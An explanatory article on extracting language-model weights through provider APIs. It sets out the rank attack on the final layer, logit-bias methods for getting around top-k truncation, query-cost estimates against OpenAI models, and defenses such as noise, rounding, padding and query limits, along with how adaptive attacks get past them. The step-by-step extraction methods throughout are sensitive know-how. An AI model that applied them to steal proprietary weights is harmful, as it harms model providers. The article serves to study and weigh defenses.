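# Noise, rounding, truncation and query limits as defenses against the recovery of model weights

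## How a model's outputs can reveal its weights

A language model is a mathematical function that takes text and returns a score for every token that could come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and a typical vocabulary holds tens of thousands of them or more. The model's weights are the numbers that determine how the function behaves. Companies such as OpenAI and Google spend heavily on training to find good weights, keep them secret, and sell access to the model through an interface that answers customers' prompts. Model extraction, or model stealing, is the attempt to work backwards from these answers to the model. Providers can make this harder by answering less precisely or less often, but doing so also hinders outside researchers who study the models through the same answers.

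### From a prompt to a probability

Each layer of a model uses its weights to turn one list of numbers into another. These lists are the model's activations. The last layer takes a list of *h* numbers and produces one raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The length *h* is called the hidden dimension, and it is much smaller than the vocabulary. In Meta's LLaMA models of 2023, *h* ranges from 4,096 to 8,192, while the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

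Logits can be any size, so the model converts them into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. Take a vocabulary of four tokens, *yes*, *no*, *maybe* and *stop*, with logits 2, 1, 3 and 1. The powers of *e* are 7.39, 2.72, 20.09 and 2.72, which add up to 32.91. The probabilities are therefore about 0.22, 0.08, 0.61 and 0.08. Most interfaces that report scores give the logarithms of these probabilities, called logprobs, which here are −1.49, −2.49, −0.49 and −2.49.

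Each logprob is the logit minus 3.49. Softmax loses only one constant per prompt, and an attacker can cancel it by subtracting the average logprob over all tokens from each logprob, as *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) does. A full set of logprobs is therefore practically as useful to an attacker as a full set of logits.

### Recovering weights and copying behavior

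Tramèr and colleagues first formalized the general problem of extraction in 2016, according to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026). The word has since covered two different activities. In functional copying, the attacker collects many of the model's answers and trains a new model, the surrogate, to give the same ones, without learning the original's weights. In parameter recovery, the attacker works out some or all of the actual weights, up to changes that leave the model's behavior the same.

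Copying a model's behavior is not evidence of recovering its weights, because two networks can agree on nearly every input anyone tries and still have quite different weights. Hasan and Vassilev (2026) make this point in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* and score the two outcomes separately for that reason. Fidelity, the literature's usual measure of a copy, covers only behavior. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) define it in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* as how closely the substitute matches the target.

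If a provider stops reporting scores and returns only text, recovering the parameters becomes much harder, but a copier can still train a surrogate on the text. Because of the geometry of the last layer, a defense can also ruin the copier's training data while leaving the weights as exposed as before.

### The rank attack

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, and Finlayson and colleagues found independently that the last layer gives itself away through its shape. Write g(p) for the *h* activations that enter the layer on prompt p, and W for the layer's weights, a matrix with one row per token and *h* columns. Then

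logits = W · g(p)

A token's logit is the dot product of its row of W with g(p). Every vector of logits is therefore a linear combination of the same *h* columns of W, and the prompt affects only the coefficients. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, logit vectors could in principle span 32,000 dimensions, but those from a model with *h* = 4,096 span at most 4,096.

The attack counts the directions in use:

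1. Send *n* random prompts, with *n* larger than any plausible *h*, and record the logit vector for each.
2. Stack the vectors into a matrix Q.
3. Compute the singular values of Q. These measure how far the collection stretches along each of its independent directions, in order from the longest to the shortest.
4. Divide each singular value by the next one and find the largest ratio. The position of that drop is the estimate of *h*.

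With exact arithmetic, the unused directions would have singular values of zero, and the attacker could find *h* by counting the nonzero values. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the unused directions get tiny values instead, and the attacker looks for the sharp drop from large values to tiny ones. With fewer than *h* prompts, there is no such drop. The attacker can save money by reading the outputs for only some of the tokens, as long as they read more than *h* of them.

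An example with the four-token vocabulary and *h* = 2 shows the whole procedure. The second column below gives the model's weights. Three prompts produce the activations (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, −1). The attacker sees only the last three columns.

| Token | Row of W | Logit, prompt 1 | Logit, prompt 2 | Logit, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| no | 0, 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| maybe | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
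| stop | 1, −1 | 1 | −2 | 4 |

Twice the first column of logits minus the second gives the third in every row, so the third prompt adds no new direction, and the singular values are 6.71, 5.48 and 0. Suppose a small error makes the interface report 2.01 instead of 2. The third singular value rises from 0 to about 0.007. The ratio of the second to the third is then about 800, against 1.2 for the first to the second, so the attacker can still easily tell that *h* = 2. The errors would hide this only if they were large enough to raise the third value close to the other two.

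The table can also illustrate a defense that makes it harder to train an accurate surrogate model but does not prevent recovery of the weights. Suppose the provider multiplies each prompt's logits by a different secret factor, say 1 for the first prompt, 5 for the second and 0.2 for the third. The probabilities change drastically, and a surrogate trained on them will learn the wrong degrees of confidence. But scaling the columns does not change their directions, so all three still lie in the same plane and the third singular value is still zero.

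### What the attacker cannot pin down

Once the attacker knows the dimension, recovering W takes little more work, but the result is still multiplied by an unknown matrix. In the toy table, the first two columns of logits equal W times a 2 × 2 matrix whose columns are (2, 1) and (1, 3). The attacker knows the product but not the 2 × 2 matrix. Carlini and colleagues apply the singular value decomposition to the logits from all the prompts at once, which improves numerical precision, and obtain W · G for some unknown *h* × *h* matrix G.

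Further queries cannot remove the uncertainty entirely. Adding the first column of the toy W to its second changes the rows to (1, 1), (0, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 0). If the earlier layers are adjusted so that the first prompt produces the activations (1, 1) instead of (2, 1), the logits are still 2, 1, 3 and 1. Carlini and colleagues prove that every transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, allows some changes of this kind, so two models with different W can give identical answers to every prompt.

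In principle, an attacker can narrow down G for most real models, because they rescale the activations to a fixed length just before the last layer. The activations then lie on a sphere, and W stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid on which every logit vector must lie. An attacker who fitted the ellipsoid would know G up to a rotation or reflection, which leaves about half as many unknown numbers.

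Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) calculated in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* that the number of outputs needed for the fit grows with the square of *h*, and the computing time with the sixth power of *h*. At September 2025 prices, the queries would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, the smallest generative model OpenAI then sold, and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion weights priced like GPT-4 Turbo. They extrapolate that the computation for a model of that size would take thousands of years, but warn that this figure is only meant to give a sense of scale. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) still treats the fit as impractical with the best known algorithm.

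In LLaMA 7B, W has about 131 million entries and G about 17 million, so an attacker who recovers W · G without learning G still has most of the information in W. W · G is also useful without G, because anyone who has it can calculate all of a prompt's logits from only *h* of them. Finlayson and colleagues estimated in 2024 that, for a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and *h* = 4,096, this reduces the number of API calls per prompt from 25,000 to about 800.

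### Results on open models

Carlini and colleagues first tested the attack on six models with published weights, where they could check the result. They assumed that the attacker sees every logit, which no commercial interface they knew of allowed. Their attacks on OpenAI's production models had to reconstruct the logits from more limited outputs. To score the recovered matrix, they chose the G that brought it closest to the true W and calculated the root-mean-square difference. This requires knowing W, so the score measures how much leaked but is not part of the attack.

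| Model | True hidden dimension | Dimension found | Error in W |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 | 4 · 10⁻⁴ |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 | 6 · 10⁻⁴ |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 | 3 · 10⁻⁵ |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4 · 10⁻⁵ |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8 · 10⁻⁵ |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 | 5 · 10⁻⁵ |

A randomly initialized weight matrix would have an error of about 2 · 10⁻², roughly thirty times the largest of these errors. The estimated dimension was within 1 of the true value for five of the six models.

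GPT-2 Small was an exception, as the attack counted 757 directions instead of 768. Carlini and colleagues examined the activations entering its last layer over 10,000 queries and also found only 757 directions at the default numerical precision. At higher precision all 768 appeared, with the last dozen or so far weaker than the rest. The attack had correctly counted the visible directions, and the lower precision had unintentionally hidden the other eleven. An error this small hardly hinders an attacker who wants to know the model's size.

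All this concerns one layer, which holds under 2 percent of the weights in LLaMA 7B. The layer's width is informative because wider models tend to be larger overall. But Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequence of recovering the layer, and no obvious way to recover the next one, because the layers further in are not linear. Researchers have fully recovered some small networks, but under conditions far from those of a commercial language model.

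Researchers have since made progress on the inner parts of transformers by assuming the attacker has more access. In *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) show how to recover the exact weights of a simplified model with a single attention head (the component that sets how much each earlier token counts), using a number of queries proportional to the square of the model's width. They also prove that with several heads, as in real models, different weights can produce identical behavior, so queries alone cannot determine which weights the model has. Hasan and Vassilev, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, used 8,193 queries to recover most of the weight directions in the first half of an inner block of small image models. Both methods require the attacker to feed chosen vectors into the component, and Hasan and Vassilev's also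 requires its raw output. A commercial interface accepts tokens and returns information only about the last layer, so neither result transfers directly.

### Five defenses and two costs

The rank attack needs many precise numbers, and each of the five defenses limits how many an attacker gets or how accurate they are. Noise adds small random amounts to the logits before the interface returns them. Rounding replaces each returned value with the nearest multiple of a fixed step, which moves it by at most half a step. Top-k truncation returns scores for only the *k* most likely tokens, and 20 is the usual maximum according to *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026). Prediction poisoning defends against functional copying by changing the returned probabilities so that a surrogate trained on them learns badly. A query limit caps the number of queries per account, which can work because extraction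 takes a great many queries, each plausible by itself, as *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) notes.

The defenses can be compared on two scales. One is how difficult they make an attack, measured by the number of queries it needs, the money those queries cost, and the error left in the recovered weights. Carlini and colleagues count queries and money separately because interfaces charge by the token but limit the rate of queries, so an attack that packs more tokens into each query can finish sooner but cost more.

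A defense can hinder research by adding error to what researchers measure. If an evaluator wants the probability of a rare and dangerous answer, and the true value is 0.004, an interface that rounds probabilities to two decimals returns zero. One that lists only the top 20 tokens may not return the probability at all. Some research also depends on the structure that the rank attack exploits. Finlayson and colleagues showed in 2024 that the space of a model's logits identifies the model, and that outsiders can use it to detect updates the provider has not announced. Hiding this space to prevent theft would also keep auditors from using it.

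Designers of defenses usually weigh protection against the quality of the model's output. Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026), for example, do this for noise in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* But output quality is a poor measure of how much a defense hinders research. If a defense changes the probabilities of tokens but not their ranking, a user who always takes the top choice gets the same output, while every probability that a researcher reads may be wrong.

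### Why the attacker must know the defense

An attack designed for clean outputs will often fail on altered ones. This is weak evidence that the defense works, because a real attacker would notice the alteration and change the method. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense. In the simplest example, the provider adds fresh noise to every answer, and the attacker sends the same prompt repeatedly and averages the answers, as Boyle and colleagues describe. Averaging a hundred answers reduces independent noise to a tenth of its original size. The noise then multiplies the number of queries the attacker needs by a hundred, which may make it worth adding, but it does not make the weights unrecoverable.

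Hasan and Vassilev's attack estimates the curvature of an inner block's output by querying at points a small step apart and dividing the differences by the square of the step. They score it by how closely the recovered weight directions align with the true ones, where 1 is perfect. The score was about 0.92 on clean outputs. Rounding the outputs to four decimals lowered it to 0.33, and the attack recovered no direction well. Taken alone, this result would suggest that rounding is a working defense.

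An attacker can get around rounding by using a larger step. A rounding error of around 0.0001, divided by the square of a step of 0.01, becomes an error of around 1. With a step of 0.3, it becomes about 0.001. When Hasan and Vassilev made only this change, the score went back to 0.92 with rounding, and rose from 0.33 to 0.91 with random noise of similar size. The attacker can choose the step without knowing the true weights, by trying several and keeping the one whose results best fit the observed outputs. Each trial may need a new set of 8,193 queries, so the five steps they tried would take about 41,000. On this one model, rounding to four decimals multiplied the attacker's queries by five at most and did not change the final error.

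Hasan and Vassilev caution that the result does not hold for every level of rounding. Coarser rounding requires a larger step, and a step that is too large itself makes the estimate of the curve inaccurate. Their experiment does not show how coarse the rounding must be for this to happen, or how such rounding would affect legitimate users.

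## The 2024 interface changes at OpenAI and Google

At the end of 2023, OpenAI's interface returned logprobs for only the five most likely next tokens, out of a vocabulary of about 100,000 in its newer models. The rank attack needs scores for more than *h* tokens on the same prompt, usually thousands. It worked despite this top-k truncation because OpenAI and Google also let users add a logit bias. In early 2024 both companies restricted the use of logit bias and logprobs together, which made the attack more expensive but not impossible. OpenAI's most capable models now return no logprobs at all, though the company has not presented that as a defense.

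### How a logit bias defeats truncation

A logit bias is a number that a user can ask the provider to add to a token's logit before applying softmax. OpenAI accepted biases from −100 to 100 on up to 300 tokens per query, according to Carlini and colleagues. Developers use the setting to ban or encourage words. On its help page, OpenAI gives the example of a recipe generator for someone who has no pot. A bias of −100 on the token for "pot" keeps the word out of the recipe, so the model may suggest a saucepan instead.

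A large positive bias pushes any token to the top of the list. The earlier vocabulary was *yes*, *no*, *maybe* and *stop*, with logits 2, 1, 3 and 1. If the interface returns only the top two logprobs, a plain query returns *maybe* at −0.49 and *yes* at −1.49. The attacker then repeats the prompt with a bias of 10 on *stop*, and the interface returns *stop* at −0.0005 and *maybe* at −8.0005. Subtracting the bias of 10 from the difference of 8 leaves −2, so the logit of *stop* is 2 below that of *maybe*. A third query, with the bias on *no*, gives the attacker the rest of the vector.

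The bias shifts every logprob, because it changes the total by which softmax divides. The shift is the same for all tokens, so the attacker can cancel it by comparing each hidden token with a reference token that appears in every answer. If R is the reference, i the hidden token and B the bias, then

logit(i) − logit(R) = logprob(i) − logprob(R) − B

where both logprobs come from the biased query.

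Each query reveals *k* − 1 new tokens in this way, so covering a vocabulary of *v* tokens takes *v*/(*k* − 1) queries per prompt. For 100,000 tokens, that is 25,000 queries when the interface returns the top 5, 100,000 when it returns the top 2, and about 5,300 when it returns the top 20. Truncation limits only how many tokens the user sees per query, so a user who can choose which tokens appear can eventually see them all.

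Researchers knew that the logit bias could be used to recover a model's full outputs before anyone had used it to recover weights. Finlayson and colleagues credit the idea to Morris and colleagues, who used it in 2023 to reconstruct hidden prompts.

In theory, the attacker can do without the reference token and learn *k* logits per query. Both groups derived a formula for this but found it unreliable. The formula depends on the difference between 1 and the combined probability of the boosted tokens, which is so small after a large bias that rounding errors swamp it. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, the method without the reference token should have needed 0.2 queries per logit but needed 0.64, because some queries had to be repeated with a different bias. The method with the reference token needed 0.25 and was more precise.

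The attackers reduced the number of queries further by making the model write several tokens in one answer. They gave four tokens a large bias and a fifth a slightly larger one. The model then repeats the fifth token, and at each step the interface returns logprobs for all five. Each step lengthens the text, so it counts as a new prompt. An answer of *m* tokens reveals four logits on each of *m* prompts, so the attack needs 1/(4*m*) queries per logit.

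### What the attack cost on production models

Carlini and colleagues had known of the attack since 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realized it would work on commercial interfaces. They had a working version in November and notified the providers in December. On December 15, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company widened access to the scores the attack uses by adding logprobs to Chat Completions, its interface for chat models.

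With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five models that the company offered on January 1, 2024. OpenAI confirmed that they had found the exact hidden dimension of all five.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Queries to find it | Cost | Queries for the last layer | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million | $1 | under 20 million | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million | $2 | under 40 million | $12 |
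| babbage-002 | 1,536 | under 4 million | $2 | under 4 million (estimate) | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | under 40 million | $200 | under 400 million (estimate) | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | under 40 million | $800 | under 400 million (estimate) | $8,000 (estimate) |

Only the first two rows, for ada and babbage, are evidence that the attack recovers the last layer of a production model. The recovered weights had errors of 5 · 10⁻⁴ for ada and 7 · 10⁻⁴ for babbage, about the same as on the open GPT-2 models. The paper's text reports success with both attacks on all five models, but its results table marks the last-layer attack as not implemented on the other three, to keep the weights secure. The costs for those three were extrapolated from the models' size. The 4 million queries listed for babbage-002's last layer are probably a misprint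 for 40 million, since in every other row recovering the layer takes ten times as many queries as recovering the dimension.

Attacking the two gpt-3.5-turbo models takes similar numbers of queries, but one attack costs four times as much as the other. This may be partly because the chat interface adds about seven billed tokens to every query. In the simplest form of the attack, these raise the number of billed tokens per logit from 0.5 to 2.25.

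OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the dimension of the gpt-3.5-turbo models, but Finlayson and colleagues published a guess. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo, for under $1,000, and found that the singular values dropped at an index between 4,600 and 4,650. They chose 4,096 as their guess because designers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs can only increase the measured dimension. Most known models of that width have around 7 billion weights, so they thought gpt-3.5-turbo likely used about as many for each token. The total could be much higher if the model is a mixture of experts, a design that activates only some of its weights at a time. The guess is more than 500 below the measured value, and no one outside OpenAI can easily check it.

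### What the companies changed

Google changed its interface after the standard 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Carlini and colleagues describe both changes as limits on queries that combine a logit bias with logprobs. They give no further details of Google's change.

OpenAI's change is clearer than Google's. Its API still accepts a logit bias and a request for logprobs in the same query, but the bias no longer affects the returned logprobs. Evaluators had relied on the bias to restrict the top five tokens to a chosen set. A developer who had done the same reported in the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now* that the bias still influenced which token the model chose, but not the logprobs.

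At almost the same time, OpenAI relaxed its truncation. A user in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* found that from about March 4 the interface returned the top 20 logprobs instead of the top 5. This gives researchers four times as many scores but helps an attacker very little, because neither can choose which 20 tokens appear. Under the old rules, the change would have cut the attacker's queries by almost four fifths.

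Separating the bias from the logprobs could still have left the logits exposed. If a user can force the model to write a particular token and the interface reports that token's true logprob, an attacker can read the logprobs for the whole vocabulary one token at a time. This would take about one query per logit, only four times as many as before. A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* writes that OpenAI masks the probability of any sampled token ranked below the top 20, which would prevent this attack.

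OpenAI did not announce the change in its *Changelog*, where the entries for March 2024 concern only the Assistants API, a separate product. In the forum thread *Logit_bias not working as expected*, a user gives model extraction as the reason. Carlini and colleagues provide better evidence. They write that both companies made their changes in response to the attack, and they were well placed to know, since nine of the fourteen authors were at Google DeepMind and one was at OpenAI. This is still the researchers' account, not a statement of policy by either company.

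OpenAI had made a similar change in 2023. Until then, users could request logprobs for the tokens of their own prompt by combining the logprobs and echo settings. This would have let the attacker collect scores for every prefix of a long prompt in one query. OpenAI prohibited the combination but still allowed each setting on its own.

### The price of a logit without logprobs

The bias still affects which token the model outputs, so an attacker can still use it to learn something about the logits. Carlini and colleagues analyzed attacks that use this effect, as well as attacks on an interface between the old and new ones.

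Suppose an interface returns only the logprob of the single most likely token, and allows a bias of only 0 or −1. The user can no longer push a chosen token into view. But lowering a token's logit by 1 makes all the others slightly more likely, and the size of the effect depends on how likely the lowered token was. In the toy vocabulary, a bias of −1 on *stop* raises the logprob of *maybe* from −0.494 to −0.440. If y is the top token's logprob before the change and y′ its logprob afterwards, the probability of the hidden token is

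p = (e^(y − y′) − 1) / (1/e − 1)

This correctly gives 0.083 for *stop*. The method needs one query per logit once the attacker has y, but it is imprecise for rare tokens. If the hidden token has a probability of one in ten million, the top logprob changes by only about 0.00000006.

Without logprobs, the attacker sets the temperature to 0, so that the model always writes the token with the highest logit, and looks for the smallest bias that makes it write a hidden token. For *stop*, that bias is 2. The attacker starts with a bias of 50 and keeps halving it. The model writes *stop* at 50, 25, 12.5, 6.25 and 3.125, but *maybe* at 1.5625. The threshold lies between 1.5625 and 3.125, and each further query halves that interval. After ten queries in total, the attacker knows that the threshold is between 1.95 and 2.05.

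An attacker learns more from each query by biasing many tokens at once than by testing one at a time. If the attacker biases 300 tokens and the model returns one of them, that token's biased logit must be at least as high as each of the others, which gives hundreds of inequalities from a single query. The attacker uses them to narrow the possible range of every logit, then chooses new biases. This works best when every token has about the same chance of being returned, because a predictable answer adds little information. The table gives the number of queries that Carlini and colleagues needed and the precision they reached, measured as the number of binary digits to which the recovered logits match the true ones.

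| Scores returned | Method | Queries per logit | Precision (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | Compare four tokens with a reference | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Top 5 | Solve for all five tokens | 0.64 | 11.5 |
| Top 1 | Lower one token by 1 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| None | Search one token at a time | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| None | Search many tokens together | 5.4 | 15.7 |
| None | Search many tokens with balanced chances | 3.7 | 18.0 |

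Returning only the top logprob instead of the top five multiplies the number of queries by four, and removing logprobs entirely multiplies it by about fifteen. Carlini and colleagues put the difference in the attack's overall cost at about tenfold. The top-1 interface is a stronger defense than its query count suggests, because its logits are accurate to only 6 bits, and the attacker would have to repeat queries to match the 18 bits available from the best search without logprobs. An attacker who needs precise values may do better to ignore the logprob and search.

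No cleverer method of searching can reduce the cost much further. If a query can bias *N* tokens, the answer is effectively one of *N* possible tokens, and so carries at most log₂(*N*) bits of information. A logit that could lie anywhere in a range of width *B*, and that the attacker wants to within an error of ε, contains log₂(*B*/ε) bits. Recovering it must therefore take at least

log₂(*B*/ε) / log₂(*N*)

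queries on average. With OpenAI's limits of *B* = 100 and *N* = 300, each answer carries at most 8.2 bits. A precision of 6 bits requires at least 1.5 queries per logit, and 23 bits requires about 3.6. At the 18 bits of the best attack the bound is about 3.0, against the 3.7 that Carlini and colleagues needed.

The bound assumes that each logit is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range and is independent of the rest. Carlini and colleagues point out that real logits probably cluster around a typical value. An attacker who used this would start with less uncertainty and could need fewer queries than the formula gives. Logits are also not independent across prompts, because all the logit vectors lie in the same *h*-dimensional space.

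### Why later outputs are cheaper

Because of this dependence, an attacker who has collected *h* independent logit vectors can calculate a later one from only *h* of its logits, as Finlayson and colleagues do.

In the earlier table, the first two prompts gave the logits (2, 1, 3, 1) and (1, 3, 4, −2). Suppose the attacker knows both and learns that a third prompt gives *yes* a logit of 3 and *no* a logit of −1. If the third vector is a times the first plus b times the second, then 2a + b = 3 and a + 3b = −1, so a = 2 and b = −1. The attacker can then calculate the logits for *maybe* (2) and *stop* (4) without querying them. The number of queries needed for a new output therefore grows with the hidden dimension, not the vocabulary size.

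This weakens the protection from withholding logprobs. For a model with 100,000 tokens and *h* = 4,096, the best search without logprobs would take about 370,000 queries for each of the first full outputs and 15,000 for each later one. Finlayson and colleagues estimate 800,000 for a first output, based on searching one token at a time. That seems too low for the precision they assume, because they appear to have used a base-10 logarithm where repeated halving requires base 2. The correct number would be about 2.7 million. Either way, the outputs need to be collected only once, and whoever collects them can publish them. They stay valid until the provider changes the last layer.

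Finlayson and colleagues estimated that the initial collection would cost $512 with top-5 logprobs, at about $5 per million queries. The estimate by Carlini and colleagues for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct implies the same price. At 3.7 queries per logit, the collection would take 1.5 billion queries and cost about $7,600. An attacker who wanted only the hidden dimension could read about 4,100 tokens on each of about 4,100 prompts, which would take about 62 million queries and cost around $310. On these figures, OpenAI's change made the attack more expensive, but a company could still afford it, and many individuals could afford to find the hidden dimension.

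Both figures assume that the search works as well on a live interface as it did in testing. Carlini and colleagues used the top-5 method for all their attacks on production models. Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's interface did not always return the same logprobs for the same query, perhaps because different machines produced slightly different results. They modeled this as a random choice among several versions of each output, and told the versions apart by the gap between the logprobs of two unbiased tokens. With four versions, the number of calls per output rose from 25,000 to 133,000. A search without logprobs would face the same problem near each threshold, where a small difference between versions changes the top token. OpenAI's 2024 interface still returned the unbiased top logprobs with each answer, so an attacker could still have identified the version.

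### Removing the logit bias

Finlayson and colleagues considered removing the logit-bias setting and concluded that this would work as a defense, because no one knew how to recover full outputs without it. Carlini and colleagues agree that their own attack depended on logit bias, and note that Anthropic was not vulnerable because it had never allowed logit-bias queries.

Counting equations and unknowns supports the claim. A prompt produces *h* unknown activations, say 4,096, while the top 20 logprobs give only 19 differences between logits. For almost any weights in the last layer, some set of 4,096 activations would produce those 19 numbers, so they reveal almost nothing about the model's actual weights. Sending more prompts does not help, because each adds thousands of unknowns and only 19 equations. The attacker can write a new prompt that makes a particular token likely, but that prompt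 has new activations, so its scores cannot be combined with those from the old one. The attacker's only other information is that every unlisted token scores below the twentieth, which is much weaker than knowing its score.

This argument covers only scores from a fixed top 20, and other settings may leak more. Carlini and colleagues suggest that an unrestricted temperature setting could. The temperature divides every logit before softmax, so a high value makes rare tokens more common, and an attacker could estimate their probabilities by sampling many times. But even if the temperature made all 100,000 tokens equally likely, estimating each probability to within 1 percent would require seeing each token about 10,000 times, for a total of a billion samples for one prompt. The top-5 attack needed 25,000 queries for the same prompt and gave far more precise values.

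Removing the logit bias would also inconvenience legitimate users. Researchers use it to make a model's output follow a fixed format and to imitate the effects of fine-tuning without changing the weights. Removing it would also end audits for unannounced model updates, because those audits need the same full outputs as the attack.

Carlini and colleagues propose replacing the bias with a list of tokens that the model may not use, which would preserve some of these uses. They expect this to prevent the attack, but that would depend on how it was implemented. If the returned logprobs took account of the list, a user could block the top 20 tokens, read the next 20, block those, and continue down the vocabulary. A limit of 300 blocked tokens would stop this at about 320 scores per prompt, well below *h* for any of the production models they attacked. Without such a limit, the provider would have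 to compute the logprobs as if the list were empty, as OpenAI now does with the bias.

Both groups also considered changing the model instead of the interface, so that its logits no longer lie in a low-dimensional space. Users could then keep the bias and precise scores. Carlini and colleagues describe adding a layer wider than the vocabulary, followed by a nonlinear step before the output. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the final layer alone would have more than 10 billion weights. Finlayson and colleagues point to existing designs that avoid the problem more efficiently, but a provider would still have to train a new model.

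### Logprobs on OpenAI's models in 2026

OpenAI has since restricted logprobs much further than it did in March 2024, mainly on its reasoning models, which generate intermediate text before they answer. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the logprob settings from any request unless the reasoning effort is "none". Neither GPT-6.1 Sol nor GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model, supports "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so they can return logprobs when they answer without reasoning.

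For earlier models, the most detailed evidence comes from users who tried the interface. One user reports in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* that no reasoning model has returned logprobs since o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024. The thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* has test results for several models from GPT-5.1 onward, and *Temperature in GPT-5 models* has one user's list of the settings that gpt-5-chat-latest accepts.

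| Model | Logprobs returned | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning effort "none" | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.4 | Top 20 in the latest test, after earlier errors | *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-codex | The chosen token, but errors when users asked for the top 2 or more | *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* |
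| GPT-5.1 | At least the top 5 | *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* |
| gpt-5-chat-latest | None, but accepts a logit bias | *Temperature in GPT-5 models* |
| o1-preview and later o-series models, GPT-5 | None | *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* |

The errors on GPT-5.2 and its successors look like faults rather than a policy. The interface returned a generic server error instead of the message it returns for models that do not support logprobs. A user later obtained the top 20 logprobs from GPT-5.4, while the same request still failed on GPT-5.4 mini.

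If the user's test is right, gpt-5-chat-latest accepted a logit bias but returned no logprobs, which is the kind of interface Carlini and colleagues designed their searches for. An attacker could in principle still have recovered the model's last layer, at the higher price. A researcher who wanted the probability of one particular answer would have had to run the same kind of search or estimate the probability by sampling many answers.

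OpenAI doesn't explain why developers must remove certain settings for GPT-6. These also include temperature and top_p, which control how the model samples tokens. Removing the temperature setting blocks the alternative route that Carlini and colleagues suggested, but the restriction applies whenever the model reasons, which suggests that it has more to do with how OpenAI runs reasoning models than with preventing extraction. Outside researchers can no longer read any token probabilities from GPT-6 Astra.

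## Noise added to a language model's logits

A provider can add noise to the logits instead of withholding token scores. The noise must be large enough to hide the drop in singular values that the rank attack relies on, but small enough to leave the model useful. An attacker can average away noise that changes with every query, so Boyle and colleagues propose using a secret key to generate noise that stays the same each time a prompt is repeated. On Mistral-7B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 4,096, some versions of this noise withstood every attack they tried. Those versions either lowered the model's test scores or greatly distorted its probabilities, and an attacker who collects many more prompts could probably still find the hidden dimension when the provider uses one of the simpler versions.

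### Noise and padding in the 2024 attack paper

Carlini and colleagues tested noise as a defense against their own attack. They added Gaussian noise to the logits they had recovered from GPT-2, ada and babbage, repeated the rest of the attack, and measured how the error in the recovered layer changed with the amount of noise. They assumed that a repeated prompt would get the same noise, so an attacker could not remove it by averaging. The experiment was preliminary and did not measure how much worse the noise made the models' answers.

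Providers often save memory by storing weights in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, which slightly changes every logit. The attack on LLaMA 7B still found the same hidden dimension with the same number of queries at all three precisions. This is expected, because rounding the weights changes the numbers in the last layer but not how many columns it has.

Carlini and colleagues also proposed disguising the model's width. The provider adds extra columns to the last layer, at right angles to the existing ones, and appends random Gaussian numbers to the activations each time the model runs. The extra columns must be small enough to leave the predictions nearly unchanged but large enough to look real. They padded GPT-2 Small from 768 dimensions to 1,024 in this way, and the singular values then dropped at the false width.

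This defense requires very little of researchers, but it fails if the appended numbers are new for every query. An attacker can send the same prompt twice and subtract one answer from the other. The real part of the logits cancels, leaving only a combination of the 256 false columns. The attacker can count these columns from a few hundred such differences, then subtract 256 from 1,024 to get the model's true width, 768.

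*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes a similar weakness in systems that run part of a language model in a protected area of a processor and mask data with noise built from a fixed set of *K* vectors. An attacker learns *K* by collecting noise samples until their rank stops growing. Enlarging the set only delays the attack, and the delay is proportional to *K*.

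A provider could prevent the subtraction by appending the same numbers each time a prompt is repeated. The padding would still hide only the real layer's width, because the 1,024 directions the attacker recovers include all of that layer's directions.

### How much noise hides the drop

Let A be the matrix of true logits and E the matrix of noise. The norm of E, written ‖E‖, is its largest singular value, which is the most that E can stretch any vector of length 1. Weyl's inequality, a result from 1912, limits how far the noise can move each singular value:

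|σᵢ(A + E) − σᵢ(A)| ≤ ‖E‖

where σᵢ is the *i*-th largest singular value. The values that were zero can rise to ‖E‖ at most, and the smallest true value can fall by ‖E‖ at most. If the smallest true value is more than twice ‖E‖, the two groups can't meet, and the attacker still sees a gap between them.

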